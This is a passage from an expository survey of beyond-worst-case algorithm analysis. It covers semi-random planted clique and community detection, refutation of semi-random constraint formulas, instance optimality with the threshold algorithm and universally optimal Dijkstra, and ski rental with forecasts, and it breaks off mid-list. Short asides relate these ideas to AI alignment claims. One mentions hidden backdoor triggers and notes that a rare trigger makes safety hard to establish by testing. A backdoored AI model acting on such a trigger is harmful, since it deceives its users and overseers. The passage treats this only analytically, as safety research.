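Blum and Spencer introduced semi-random graphs in 1995 to study colouring vertices so that neighbours get different colours. In the clique version, a random graph is generated with a planted clique, and then an adversary who sees the whole graph and knows the planted clique can delete any edges outside that clique. The changes made by this *monotone adversary* appear to help the algorithm, because the planted clique stays intact while competing cliques can only shrink.

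The help is enough to make neighbour counting fail. With k = 1,000, each clique member has edges to about 4,500 vertices outside the clique. Suppose the adversary deletes 600 of these edges for each member, spread evenly over the outsiders. Members drop from about 5,500 neighbours to 4,900, while outsiders lose about 67 each and keep about 4,930. The 1,000 vertices with the most neighbours are then nearly all outsiders.

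The eigenvector method fails too. The adversary can divide the 9,000 outsiders into two halves and delete half the edges between them. This creates an eigenvalue of about 1,125, more than twice the clique's eigenvalue of about 500. The second eigenvector then separates the two halves and is close to zero on the clique.

Feige, in *Introduction to Semi-Random Models*, describes an algorithm that survives, which he and Krauthgamer published in 2000. It relies on a number ϑ(G) that semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming to vectors, can compute in polynomial time. Give each vertex i a vector xᵢ of length 1, with the condition that vertices that are not neighbours get perpendicular vectors. Choose one more unit vector d, and make

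Σᵢ (d · xᵢ)²

as large as possible. The maximum is ϑ(G). If G contains a clique of size k, then ϑ(G) is at least k, because every member can take xᵢ = d and contribute 1.

Deleting an edge adds a condition, so it cannot increase ϑ. Feige and Krauthgamer proved that if k is at least some constant times √n, then with high probability ϑ equals k on the random graph with its planted clique. After the adversary's deletions, ϑ is still at most k, and it is at least k because the clique is intact. A vertex can be tested by removing it and computing ϑ again. The result is k − 1 if the vertex belongs to the clique and k if it does not.

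Neighbour counts and eigenvectors reveal the clique only when the rest of the graph looks as if its edges were chosen by coin tosses. Real networks don't look like that. A social network, for instance, includes people who have many contacts but belong to no close community. Feige calls the danger "over-fitting" to a particular input distribution. He gives another example from communication, in which a noisy channel flips each transmitted bit with probability p. If a decoding method works at exactly p but fails when an adversary may lower the probability for some bits, it is probably tuned to the model, because the adversary can only reduce the noise.

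### Decoys

In 2001, Feige and Kilian gave the adversary more power by letting it add as well as delete edges between any two vertices outside the clique. With n = 10,000 vertices and a clique of size k = 1,000, there are about 50 million pairs of vertices. The adversary controls 81% of them, 1% lie inside the clique, and the remaining 18%, which have one end in the clique, are connected at random. In the strongest version, the adversary may also delete edges from that last group.

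The ϑ method fails here because edges added among the outsiders can push ϑ far above k. The goal also has to change. Finding the largest clique is hopeless in general, since the adversary can place a worst-case instance among the outsiders. The adversary can also divide the 9,000 outsiders into nine groups of 1,000, turn each group into a clique, and decide by coin toss whether to connect each pair between groups. All ten cliques then look alike, so no amount of computation can identify the planted one.

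Algorithms for this model therefore return a short list of about n/k cliques that includes the planted one. Choosing the planted clique from the list requires more information. *Does robustness imply tractability?* (Steinhardt, 2017) provides it by giving the algorithm one random member of the planted clique. The task is then to tell a member of a community who the other members are.

For several years the best polynomial-time algorithms needed k of order n^(2/3). *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (Buhai, Kothari and Steurer, 2022) reaches k = n^(1/2+ε) for any ε > 0, but in time n^O(1/ε), so the exponent grows without limit as k approaches √n. *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* (Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) gives a much simpler algorithm that runs in time about n^2.87 and works for k of order √n·(log n)². *Semirandom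 Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (Guruswami and Wang, 2025) gives a sharper analysis of the same method that lowers the required k to order √(n log n).

The method represents each vertex as a row of n entries, +1 for a neighbour and −1 otherwise, and scores two rows by the number of positions where they agree minus the number where they disagree. Two clique members agree on all k clique positions and match elsewhere only by chance, so their score is k, give or take about √n. A member and an ordinary outsider score 0, give or take about √n. The basic algorithm picks a vertex at random and lists every vertex that scores at least k/2 with it. If the chosen vertex is a member, the list contains the clique.

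It may also contain intruders, because the adversary can see a member's random edges and make an outsider's row resemble them. But the members' random edges are independent of one another, so one row cannot resemble many members. Błasiok and colleagues showed that it can resemble at most about n²/k² of them. There are fewer than n outsiders, so at most about n³/k² pairs of an outsider and a member can match, which is an average of n³/k³ intruders per member. This average is smaller than the clique size k only when k exceeds about n^(3/4).

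The improvement is to pick three vertices and multiply their rows entry by entry. If all three are members, the product is +1 on the clique and random elsewhere, just like a member's own row. An outsider can still imitate only about n²/k² of these products, but there are about k³ of them instead of k, so the average number of intruders per product falls to n³/k⁵. For n = 10,000 and k = 400, ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 0.1 intruders per triple. The bound for single vertices is about 15,600 each, which is useless because it exceeds the number of vertices. A random triple lies inside the clique about once in 15,600 tries, which is few enough to be practical.

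Steinhardt proved that no algorithm, however slow, can succeed when k is much smaller than √n. In his construction, every vertex belongs to several cliques that look equally likely to be the planted one, and any two cliques share at most one vertex. An exhaustive search could find a planted clique of 30 among 10,000 vertices in the fully random graph, but no algorithm can do so against this adversary. In this setting, the smallest cliques that any algorithm can find are nearly the same size as the smallest that fast algorithms can find. Steinhardt asks whether finding much smaller cliques is meaningful or merely exploits details of the random model.

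The algorithm of Buhai and colleagues still works when an adversary deletes edges between the clique and the outsiders, but the simpler algorithm does not, because it needs that 18% of the pairs to be random. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that such deletions, which seem to make the clique easier to find, may raise the clique size that fast algorithms need, though this remains open.

### Help that makes a problem impossible

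Help of this kind is known to make a related problem, community detection, harder. In this problem, n vertices are split at random into two communities of about equal size, and each pair is joined by an edge with probability a/n if both vertices are in the same community and b/n otherwise, where a > b. The goal is to recover the communities more accurately than by guessing. This is possible when (a − b)² > 2(a + b) and impossible when (a − b)² < 2(a + b). For example, when b = 1, it is possible for a = 5, since 16 > 12, but not for a = 4, since 9 < 10.

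Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015), in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?*, let a monotone adversary add edges inside communities and delete edges between them. They showed that, for any average number of neighbours above 1, there is a noise level at which recovery is possible in the random model but no algorithm can achieve it against this adversary.

The adversary looks for vertices that have exactly two neighbours, both in the other community, and deletes both edges. A small calculation suggests why this does damage. Suppose a quarter of all edges cross between communities. Then the two ends of a two-edge path belong to the same community with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. If the adversary removes the paths that cross over and come back, the probability among the remaining paths falls to 0.5625/0.9375 = 0.6. Each deleted edge was misleading alone, but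 together the two edges correctly linked vertices in the same community, and near the threshold an algorithm needs that evidence.

The loss is limited, because Moitra and colleagues proved that semidefinite programming still succeeds against every monotone adversary if the communities' distinctness exceeds the threshold by a constant factor. They also used this kind of adversary to explain why practitioners often use recursive majority in a simpler model, where a label passes down a family tree with occasional errors and the task is to guess the root's label from those of the last generation. A majority vote of that whole generation is optimal in the random model. Recursive majority instead takes a vote among each node's children, one level at a time. It needs cleaner data, but unlike the plain vote, it tolerates an adversary who controls everything below each error.

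### Constraint formulas with random signs

A constraint formula lists conditions on variables that can be true or false. In 3SAT, each condition, or clause, contains three variables, any of which may have a "not" in front of it. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails only when x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false. Whether a variable has a "not" is its *sign*. In the semi-random version, an adversary picks the three variables in each clause, and coin tosses determine the signs.

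A given assignment fails each clause with probability 1/8, whatever the adversary picks. With n variables and m clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ·(7/8)^m, which is tiny once m is clearly above 5.2n. A formula with 10,000 variables and 60,000 clauses therefore almost certainly has no solution.

Proving this for a particular formula is a harder task, called *refutation*. A refutation algorithm must always output an upper bound on the fraction of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. The refutation is weak if the bound is below 1, and strong if it is below 1 by a fixed margin. Feige mentions checking hardware designs, where a solution to the formula is a bug and a refutation shows that there is none.

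A refutation algorithm never wrongly declares a formula unsolvable, even if the signs are not random. The randomness affects only how often the algorithm gives a useful bound. An algorithm for planted cliques, however, may omit the planted clique from its list without warning if the edges assumed to be random are not.

To refute a formula, the algorithms replace its clauses by simpler constraints. Each variable takes the value +1 or −1, and each constraint requires a product of variables to equal a given sign. With two variables per constraint, let

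bias(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ rⱼ · x_a(j) · x_b(j),

where rⱼ is the sign that constraint j requires and a(j) and b(j) are its two variables. The bias is the fraction of constraints that x satisfies minus the fraction it violates. Refutation now means finding a small upper bound on the bias of every x.

When the constraints are entirely random, eigenvalues give a useful bound on the bias of any assignment, meaning the fraction of constraints it satisfies minus the fraction it violates. With 10,000 variables and a million random constraints, the bound is about 0.14, so no assignment can satisfy more than about 57% of the constraints. If an adversary uses 1% of the constraints to pair one variable with each of the others, the true maximum bias changes by at most 0.02, but the bound rises to about 0.5 because these pairs create an eigenvalue of about 100. The bound is loose because it also covers lists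 of numbers that put most of their weight on one variable, which no list of +1s and −1s can do. A semidefinite program avoids this by giving every variable a vector of the same length. With n variables and m constraints, its value stays within a factor of two of a maximum that random signs keep at order √(n/m), whichever pairs the adversary chooses.

For constraints on four variables, one can treat each pair of variables as a single new variable and proceed as before. Three variables can't be split evenly. For fully random formulas, Barak and Moitra solved this by multiplying constraints that share a variable, but the eigenvalue bound they relied on is false for some choices an adversary can make. *Strongly refuting all semi-random Boolean CSPs* (Abascal, Guruswami and Kothari, 2020) solves the semi-random case by breaking the formula into structured pieces and handling separately any variables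 that appear too often. Its algorithm strongly refutes semi-random 3SAT formulas with about n^(3/2) clauses, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known result for random formulas. For 10,000 variables, that is a million clauses, ignoring the logarithmic factors. A formula with 60,000 clauses almost certainly has no solution either, but no known polynomial-time method refutes formulas this sparse, even fully random ones.

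In *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation*, Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar (2021) let the adversary choose the signs as well, then flipped each one with probability 1%, which is smoothed analysis applied to the signs alone. Up to logarithmic factors, they got the same tradeoff between running time and number of clauses as for random formulas. For 3SAT, an algorithm that runs in time n^O(ℓ) needs about n·√(n/ℓ) clauses, so using a tenth as many clauses requires ℓ = 100 and an enormous running time. They conclude that the hard worst cases are "islands of pathology", and that the difficulty comes from the pattern of signs, not from which variables appear together.

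In the smoothed analysis of the simplex method, Gaussian noise destroyed the sparse structure of real linear programs. Flipping signs avoids this problem because every clause keeps the same three variables. But practical formulas may not have noisy signs. A formula that encodes a circuit gets its signs from the circuit's logic, so flipping 1% of them encodes a different circuit. The theorem identifies the source of the difficulty, but it does not show that hardware checking is easy.

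### Which part to leave to chance

If the roles in 3SAT are reversed, so that chance picks the variables and the adversary picks the signs, the adversary can leave out every "not", and setting all variables to true then satisfies the resulting formula. Feige did not know whether the existing refutation methods could handle the remaining cases.

David and Feige found an even sharper contrast in 2016, in the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that neighbours always differ. Each instance starts as a graph in which each colour is assigned to a third of the vertices, and every edge between two vertices of the same colour is then deleted. In the first case, the adversary chooses the graph from a class of very well-connected graphs and the colours are assigned at random. A polynomial-time algorithm can then find a colouring with high probability.

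If the graph is random and the adversary assigns the colours after seeing it, the problem becomes NP-hard for a certain range of densities, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a vast family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The random graph is large enough to contain, by chance, a copy of some small graph that is very hard to colour. The adversary finds this copy and assigns colours that keep the edges inside it but delete the edges connecting it to the rest of the graph, so colouring the whole graph requires colouring the hard copy.

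None of these papers concerns AI alignment, but anyone who writes an alignment claim with a random part must also choose what to leave to chance. Alignment researchers have, for example, let chance pick the trigger of a hidden backdoor, or sought estimates of a network's behaviour that are worst-case up to signs. The colouring results suggest that adding randomness to a model is not enough unless the randomness is believable. Feige notes that in cryptography the random model matches reality exactly, because the protocol instructs users to generate their keys at random.

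## Instance optimality and the threshold algorithm

Slowly growing request windows, Gaussian noise and random edges are assumptions about an algorithm's inputs, and a guarantee that relies on one of them can fail when it is false. Instance optimality makes no such assumption, because it compares an algorithm with other algorithms on every input, including the ones an adversary would choose.

### Rivals that have memorised the answer

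Fagin, Lotem and Naor (2001), in *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware*, gave the idea its name. Let C be a class of algorithms that solve some problem correctly. An algorithm A is instance optimal with respect to C if there is a constant c such that

cost(A, z) ≤ c · cost(B, z) for every instance z and every B in C.

Their definition also allows a fixed additive constant, and they call c the optimality ratio. Roughgarden (2010), in *Instance Optimality*, describes instance optimality as a contest. One person commits to A, and an opponent then picks both the input and the rival algorithm best suited to that input. Even then, the opponent's cost is lower by at most a factor of c.

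Instance optimality is a far stronger property than worst-case optimality. Binary search finds a name in a sorted list of a million names in about 20 steps, and no method has a better worst case. But for each list and name, some method succeeds in one step because it happens to look in the right place first.

If C contains every correct algorithm, tricks like this rule out instance optimality for many problems, including sorting. For any list z, a programmer can write an algorithm with the correct order for z built in. It checks whether that order sorts the actual input and runs MergeSort if not, so it is correct on every list. If z has a million items, the algorithm sorts z with 999,999 comparisons. But every comparison-based sorting algorithm has some input of that length on which it needs at least about 18.5 million. The ratio between these counts grows without limit as lists get longer,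 so no constant c bounds it.

### Two ranked lists

Fagin and colleagues studied databases where each object has a grade for several attributes and a separate list ranks the objects by each attribute. The task is to find the object with the best combined grade. Suppose five restaurants have scores out of 10 for food and for location, and a diner wants the highest total.

| Rank | Food | Location |
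|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 10 | D, 9 |
| 2 | B, 9 | C, 8 |
| 3 | C, 7 | B, 7 |
| 4 | D, 4 | E, 5 |
| 5 | E, 1 | A, 2 |

A program can read the next entry in a list or look up a named restaurant's score in it. The *threshold algorithm* works in rounds. In each round it reads the next entry of every list, looks up the other scores of the restaurants it finds, and remembers the best total so far. It then adds up the last score read from each list to get the threshold. No unseen restaurant can have a higher total than the threshold, because its score in each list is at most the last one read there. The algorithm stops as soon as its best total is at least the threshold.

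| Round | From the food list | From the location list | Best so far | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 10 + 2 = 12 | D: 4 + 9 = 13 | D, 13 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
| 2 | B: 9 + 7 = 16 | C: 7 + 8 = 15 | B, 16 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| 3 | C again, 15 | B again, 16 | B, 16 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

After round 3 the algorithm returns B without ever seeing E. The same argument works for any way of combining grades in which raising a grade never lowers the score. After round 2, the threshold already guarantees that no other restaurant's total is more than 17/16 times B's, so a diner in a hurry could take B then.

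### Why no rival can stop much earlier

Roughgarden's lecture gives a short proof for a simplified measure that counts entries read and ignores look-ups. Suppose a correct rival algorithm reads k₁ entries of the food list and k₂ of the location list, then stops and returns a restaurant. Let b₁ and b₂ be the last scores it read from the two lists. The restaurant it returns must have a total score of at least b₁ + b₂. If the total were lower, the rival would fail on a second input that matches the first as far as the rival has read, but has one more restaurant next in both lists, with scores b₁ and b₂. The rival would behave identically on this input and return the same restaurant, even though the added one has a higher total.

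After max(k₁, k₂) rounds, the threshold algorithm has read at least as far as the rival in both lists. It has therefore seen the rival's answer, and its threshold is at most b₁ + b₂, so it stops by then. It has read at most 2 max(k₁, k₂) entries, which is at most 2(k₁ + k₂). With m lists, the factor is m.

The threshold algorithm reads six entries from the restaurant lists, but a correct algorithm can read as few as four. Three entries from the food list and one from the location list are enough, because an unseen restaurant can then total at most 7 + 9 = 16, which is B's total.

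No algorithm can improve on the factor m. Suppose that one restaurant scores 10 under every heading, and that ties put it at the top of one list and far down the others. A rival algorithm that starts with that list finishes after one read. Any fixed algorithm looks at some list last, and an adversary can put the winner at the top of that list, so the algorithm needs at least m reads.

When look-ups also cost something, the ratio becomes

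m + m(m − 1)·c_R/c_S,

where c_S is the price of reading an entry and c_R the price of a look-up. For two lists and equal prices this is 4. If a look-up costs 100 times as much as a read, it is 202, and Fagin and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm has a lower ratio for scores such as the total. They also designed a variant that makes few look-ups and spends them on the most promising objects. If no two objects tie within a list, the variant's ratio for finding the best total from two lists is at most 9, however expensive look-ups are.

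The threshold algorithm's ratio holds only against algorithms that make no *wild guesses*, Fagin and colleagues' term for looking up an object before seeing it in a list. For example, suppose two lists rank 1,000,001 objects in opposite orders. The top 500,001 in each list have grade 1 and the rest have grade 0, and an object's score is the lower of its two grades. Only the middle object scores 1. An algorithm that guesses this object needs two look-ups and can stop safely, because no score exceeds 1. Without wild guesses, an algorithm must read at least 500,001 entries before it sees that object.

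The middle object could be any of the million, so no single algorithm can guess well on all such inputs. If C includes algorithms that guess, no algorithm is instance optimal for this problem. Fagin and colleagues think little is lost by excluding them, since nobody would normally write such a program, and in some databases a program couldn't know the name of an object it had not yet encountered. They also show that the threshold algorithm is instance optimal even against algorithms that guess, provided that no two objects tie within a list and that raising all of an object's grades always raises its score.

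### Choosing the comparison class

For other problems it's less obvious which rivals to exclude. Roughgarden (2009), in *From Average-Case Analysis to Instance Optimality*, warns that if C is too large, no algorithm will be instance optimal, and if it is too small, the guarantee won't be impressive. He suggests starting with a family of probability distributions over inputs and letting C contain every algorithm that is optimal for one of them. The distributions are used only to define C, and algorithms are still compared input by input. An algorithm that is instance optimal with respect to this C has an average cost within a factor of c of the best possible for every distribution in the family.

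Suppose a commuter chooses one of ten routes every day and learns afterwards how long the delay was on each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can compete with a rival that happens to guess the best route every time. But if each day's delays were independent draws from one known distribution, the best plan would be to take the same route every day, so C contains just the ten constant plans. A simple rule picks routes at random, and the probability of picking a route shrinks exponentially with its total past delay. For every sequence of delays, including one that an adversary chooses, the rule's expected total delay is at most about 1.1 times that of the best constant plan, plus 23.

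C can be smaller still. In *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning*, Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu (2024) study methods for predicting the next bit of a sequence. They measure regret, the expected number of errors beyond those of the best constant guess. Predicting the majority so far has very low regret on random bits with a clear bias, but its regret is 2,500 on 10,000 bits that alternate between 1 and 0. Thomas Cover's more cautious method has a regret of about 40 on every sequence of that length. Banerjee and colleagues' method starts with the majority rule and switches to Cover's at most once. Its regret is at most about 1.58 times the smaller of the other two methods' regrets, plus 1, which gives a limit of about 64 on the alternating bits. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1.43.

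A constant above 1 thus seems hard to avoid, even with two rivals. In *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026) require a factor of exactly 1 in a different problem, picking the largest of several unknown numbers from a single noisy estimate of each. For any single baseline that ignores the estimates, such as picking at random, they construct a strategy that is never worse on average and sometimes better. For any two such baselines, they show that no strategy is always at least as good as both.

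### Universal optimality: fix the graph, not the weights

Another way to neutralise memorised answers is to change what counts as one instance. Roughgarden's 2010 lecture describes how Afshani, Barbay and Chan did this for problems about points in the plane, by measuring each algorithm's running time on the worst ordering of the same set of points. An algorithm that has memorised the set must then work out which listed point is which. Doing so takes about as long as sorting, so memorising the set gives no advantage.

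Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps*, apply a similar idea to graphs whose edges have lengths. The problem is to list all vertices in order of distance from a starting vertex. Full instance optimality is impossible, because a rival can have the right order built in and verify it in time proportional to the size of the graph. They therefore define the cost of an algorithm on a graph G as its running time for the worst choice of lengths w:

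cost(A, G) = max over w of time(A, G, w).

An algorithm is *universally optimal* if, on every graph, its worst-case cost over all edge weights is within a constant factor of the best that any correct algorithm achieves on that graph. On a road map, for instance, the layout of the roads is fixed and the worst case is taken over all possible travel times. Even an algorithm designed for that one map can't have a much better worst case than a universally optimal one.

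Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959, solves the problem by keeping a pool of vertices it has reached but not yet settled. It repeatedly removes the vertex with the shortest known distance and uses its edges to reach new vertices or shorten the known distances of others. The pool is stored in a data structure called a heap. With the Fibonacci heap, which Fredman and Tarjan invented for this purpose, the running time on n vertices and m edges is at most proportional to m + n log n. No algorithm can improve on that bound as a function of n and m alone, but on some graphs Dijkstra's algorithm with this heap is far slower than necessary.

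Suppose the starting vertex has edges to 1,000 dead ends and to the first vertex of a chain of 1,000,000 vertices. If the whole chain is shorter than every edge to a dead end, the algorithm goes through the chain while the 1,000 dead ends stay in the pool. Removing a vertex from a Fibonacci heap of that size takes on the order of log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 steps, or 10 million for the chain. But another algorithm could add up the lengths along the chain, sort the dead ends separately and merge the two lists, which takes on the order of a million steps.

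Haeupler and colleagues designed a heap in which the time to remove an item grows with the logarithm of the number of items inserted since it arrived, counting the item itself. Each vertex in the chain after the first is removed before anything else arrives, so that number is 1 and the removal takes constant time. Items that arrived earlier, such as the dead ends, no longer slow it down. According to *Heaps and Their Working Sets* (2026), any heap with this property works, provided that inserting an item or lowering its distance still takes constant time. *Simpler Universally Optimal Dijkstra* (2025) describes the heap that Haeupler and colleagues designed as a collection of on the order of log log n Fibonacci heaps.

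To prove optimality, let D be the number of orders that some choice of lengths can produce on the graph. Each comparison at best halves the number of orders still possible, so any algorithm needs at least log₂ D comparisons for some lengths. It also needs time proportional to m to inspect the edges. Haeupler and colleagues proved that Dijkstra's algorithm with the new heap takes time proportional to m + log D on every graph. In the example, the chain keeps its order and the 1,000 dead ends can appear anywhere in it, so log₂ D is about 20,000, which is small compared with the million edges.

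The guarantee covers only ordering the vertices. If the task is just to compute the distances, a 2025 algorithm by Duan and others is faster than Dijkstra's on sparse graphs. And since the adversary picks the lengths, another algorithm may still be much faster on a particular day's travel times. Rozhoň, one of the inventors of the new heap, places universal optimality between instance optimality and worst-case optimality on his web page *instance optimality*.

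### A relative promise

An instance-optimal algorithm A may still perform badly on an input z if every algorithm B in C does too, because the guarantee only bounds cost(A, z) relative to cost(B, z). For example, the threshold algorithm reads about a million entries on the two opposite lists of a million objects. This is within its guarantee, since every algorithm that doesn't guess must read at least half as many.

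An instance-optimality guarantee is most useful when some instances are much easier than others. Rozhoň gives the example of estimating the average of an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 by sampling. To be accurate to within 0.01, the standard method takes on the order of 10,000 samples whatever the quantity. An instance-optimal method uses a few samples to gauge how much the quantity varies, then decides how many more it needs. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it needs on the order of 125 samples.

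These papers do not discuss AI alignment, but their definition translates directly. For a training method T, the claim would be

for every world w and every method B in C, cost(T, w) ≤ c · cost(B, w).

If cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the multiplicative constant c makes no difference. The claim then means that T ends in catastrophe only in worlds where every method in C does too. The additive constant would have to be 0, because if it were 1, the claim would hold even if T ended in catastrophe in every world.

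This standard avoids deciding which worlds are plausible but requires choosing the methods in C. In many worlds, some reckless method turns out well by luck. If C includes all such methods, T must be safe wherever any method is, which is close to the worst-case standard. A small C makes the claim easier to meet but less valuable. Alignment researchers have proposed particular rivals for related purposes. Christiano's unaligned benchmark is a capable AI built without solving alignment, whose performance a safe AI should match. In the Alignment Research Center's conjectures, the rival is sampling, whose accuracy methods of explaining neural networks should match.

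Proving the claim would not show that T is safe, because T may fail if every method in C fails in the actual world. If cost is the probability of catastrophe, the constant also matters, since a ratio of 4 would allow T a 20% risk where the best method in C has 5%.

The proof for the threshold algorithm also relies on comparing it only with algorithms that are correct on every input. This rules out any algorithm that stops too early, since it would be wrong on some input. Without that requirement, a program that always answers "B" would win on the restaurant lists without reading them. There is no similar requirement to impose on the methods in C, because nobody knows of a training method that is safe in every world.

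A closer analogue would be a safety test that always gives the right verdict and, on each AI system, needs at most c times as many trials as any other test that is always right. Fagin and colleagues point out that an instance-optimal algorithm takes about as much work as the shortest proof that its answer is correct. For AI systems, proofs of danger and proofs of safety may differ greatly in length. One bad output proves danger, so a lucky guess at a rare hidden trigger would be enough in a single trial, while proving safety by trials alone could mean trying every input.

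## Hedging or testing an assumption that may be false

Except for instance optimality, the intermediate standards described so far all assume something about the input. Algorithm designers can hedge against a false assumption by choosing an algorithm that does well if the assumption holds and not too badly if it fails. Or they can test the assumption on the data and decline to answer when the data fail the test.

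### Renting or buying skis

The standard example of hedging is a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day, and buying them costs 100. With hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of 100 and the number of days. A skier with no information can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which costs at most 199 when 100 would have been enough. This rule's competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost, is 1.99, and no deterministic rule has a lower one.

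*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first version 2018) gives the skier a forecast of the number of days and assumes nothing about its quality. The obvious rule is to buy on the first day if the forecast is for at least 100 days, and otherwise to rent throughout. Its cost exceeds the optimum by at most the error in the forecast. But if the forecast is for 20 days and the season lasts 10,000, the skier pays 10,000 instead of 100, and the ratio of cost to optimum grows without limit as the season lengthens.

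Two numbers describe how well a rule uses a forecast. Let c(η) be its worst competitive ratio when the forecast is wrong by η days. The rule is

- β-*consistent* if c(0) ≤ β;
- γ-*robust* if c(η) ≤ γ for every η.

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii introduced these terms in work on paging. The obvious rule for skis is 1-consistent, but not γ-robust for any γ.

Kumar and colleagues add a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where smaller values mean more trust. If the forecast is for at least b days, the skier buys on day λb, rounded up. With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 after renting for 49 days, for a total cost of 149. The best possible cost is 100 if the forecast is right and 50 if the season ends on day 50. The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ, always with a forecast of a long season.

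| λ | Buy on day | Total cost | Ratio if the season is long | Ratio if it ends that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 109 | 1.09 | 10.9 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 124 | 1.24 | 4.96 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 149 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 100 | 199 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

If the forecast is for a short season, the skier waits until day b/λ to buy, which is day 200 when b = 100 and λ = 0.5. Waiting costs nothing extra if the forecast is right, but the skier pays 299 instead of 100 if the season lasts 200 days or more. In general, the rule is (1 + λ)-consistent and (1 + 1/λ)-robust.

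No deterministic rule can improve on this trade-off for large b, and the proof is short. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give a version of it. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season and the skier wants to pay at most 150 if it is right. She must then buy by day 51, since 50 days of rent and the purchase come to 150. An adversary who knows her rule ends the season on the day she buys. On day 51 she has paid 150 where 51 would have done, a ratio of 2.94, and buying earlier makes the ratio worse. For general b, a (1 + λ)-consistent rule must buy by day λb + 1, so its robustness is at least

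1 + (b − 1)/(λb + 1),

which approaches 1 + 1/λ as b grows.

Choosing the purchase day at random helps because the adversary no longer knows it in advance. For λ = 0.5 and large b, Kumar and colleagues' randomized rule is about 1.27-consistent and 2.54-robust. Wei and Zhang proved that this trade-off is the best possible.

### Forecasts that are nearly right

Consistency and robustness are both worst cases over all forecasts, so a rule may have the best possible combination of the two and still waste money on particular forecasts. Li, Christianson and Li (2025) found in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that the deterministic rule above has this flaw. If the forecast is for fewer than 100 days, buying on day 100 instead of day 200 costs the same when the forecast is right and lowers the worst-case cost from 299 to 199.

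The skier can also do better when the forecast is slightly above 100 days. If the forecast is for 110 days, she can rent for 110 days and buy only if the season lasts longer. She then pays 110 if the forecast is right, compared with 149 before. If it is wrong, she pays at most 210, and her worst-case ratio is 2.1, compared with 2.98 before. But the forecast now counts as right only if the season lasts exactly 110 days, and if it lasts one day longer, she pays the full 210. Li and colleagues therefore also define a form of consistency that tolerates small errors.

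An algorithm is called *brittle* if an arbitrarily small error in the forecast can lead to its worst ratio. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, show this for a person searching for an object on a long road without knowing which direction it is in. Without a forecast, the best deterministic plan is to go back and forth, doubling the distance each time, which covers at most 9 times the direct distance. With a forecast of the location, the searcher can scale the trips so that one turns around exactly there. This lowers the ratio to 3 if the forecast is perfect and keeps it at most 9 if the forecast is wrong. But if the object lies a metre past the forecast location, the searcher turns back just short of it, makes a trip twice as long in the other direction, and travels about 9 times the direct distance.

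Benomar and Perchet address this by overshooting the forecast by a random amount. One setting of their method raises the ratio for a perfect forecast from 3 to 4, but lowers the expected ratio for a forecast that falls 1% short from 9 to at most 4.24. The worst case is still 9. I think this is a better tradeoff than the optimal pair of 3 and 9, since forecasts are almost never perfect.

Real forecasts often give a range of possibilities instead of one number. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) give the skier a probability distribution over season lengths, while the actual length comes from a different, unknown distribution. They measure the error η as the average number of days by which one must shift the forecast's probability to get the true distribution. They compare the skier's plan with the best plan for someone who knows the true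 distribution.

The rule finds the best plan for the forecast and then buys √b days later, which is 10 days here. The delay adds at most 10 to the cost. In return, a season that was forecast to end before the planned purchase leads to a purchase only if it overruns by more than 10 days. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most η/10. A needless purchase wastes about 100, so the expected waste is at most about 10η, or √b·η in general.

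A badly wrong forecast could still keep the skier renting for years. The rule therefore sets a deadline for buying, √b days after the point where the forecast gives a probability of at most 1/√b that the season will last longer. The deadline limits the loss to order b·log b, however bad the forecast. Cui and Dinitz proved that any rule that loses only order √b when the forecast is right must lose order b·log b on some wrong forecasts. Buying on the first day, which ignores the forecast, never loses more than b, so the worst case for any such rule is worse by a factor of log b.

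All of these hedges depend on a fallback with a known price, which for the skier is buying skis for 100. When the only possible loss is a catastrophe, there is no useful ratio to bound. The nearest equivalent of robustness would be a safeguard that prevents the catastrophe even when the main assumption is false, such as keeping the system away from anything it could damage irreversibly. Consistency would then measure how much of its usefulness the system keeps under the safeguard when the assumption is true. This comparison does not appear in the papers on forecasts, where the skier can afford every loss.

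### Testing what the learner assumes

Testing suits problems where the algorithm receives a lot of data before it has to answer. For example, a learner may have to label points in n-dimensional space as positive or negative after an adversary has corrupted an unknown fraction of its training labels. It must do nearly as well as the best *halfspace*, a rule that labels a point by which side of a flat boundary it is on. If the best halfspace mislabels a fraction opt of the examples, the learner may mislabel a fraction of at most opt + ε. When the points follow a Gaussian distribution, known algorithms achieve this in time n^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With no assumption about the points, every known algorithm takes time exponential in n.

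A learner of the fast kind has a drawback that *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) puts plainly: if the data do not have the assumed property, its behaviour is undefined. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, therefore pair the learner with a tester, which looks at the data and accepts or rejects them. The pair must meet two conditions:

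- if the points come from the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4;
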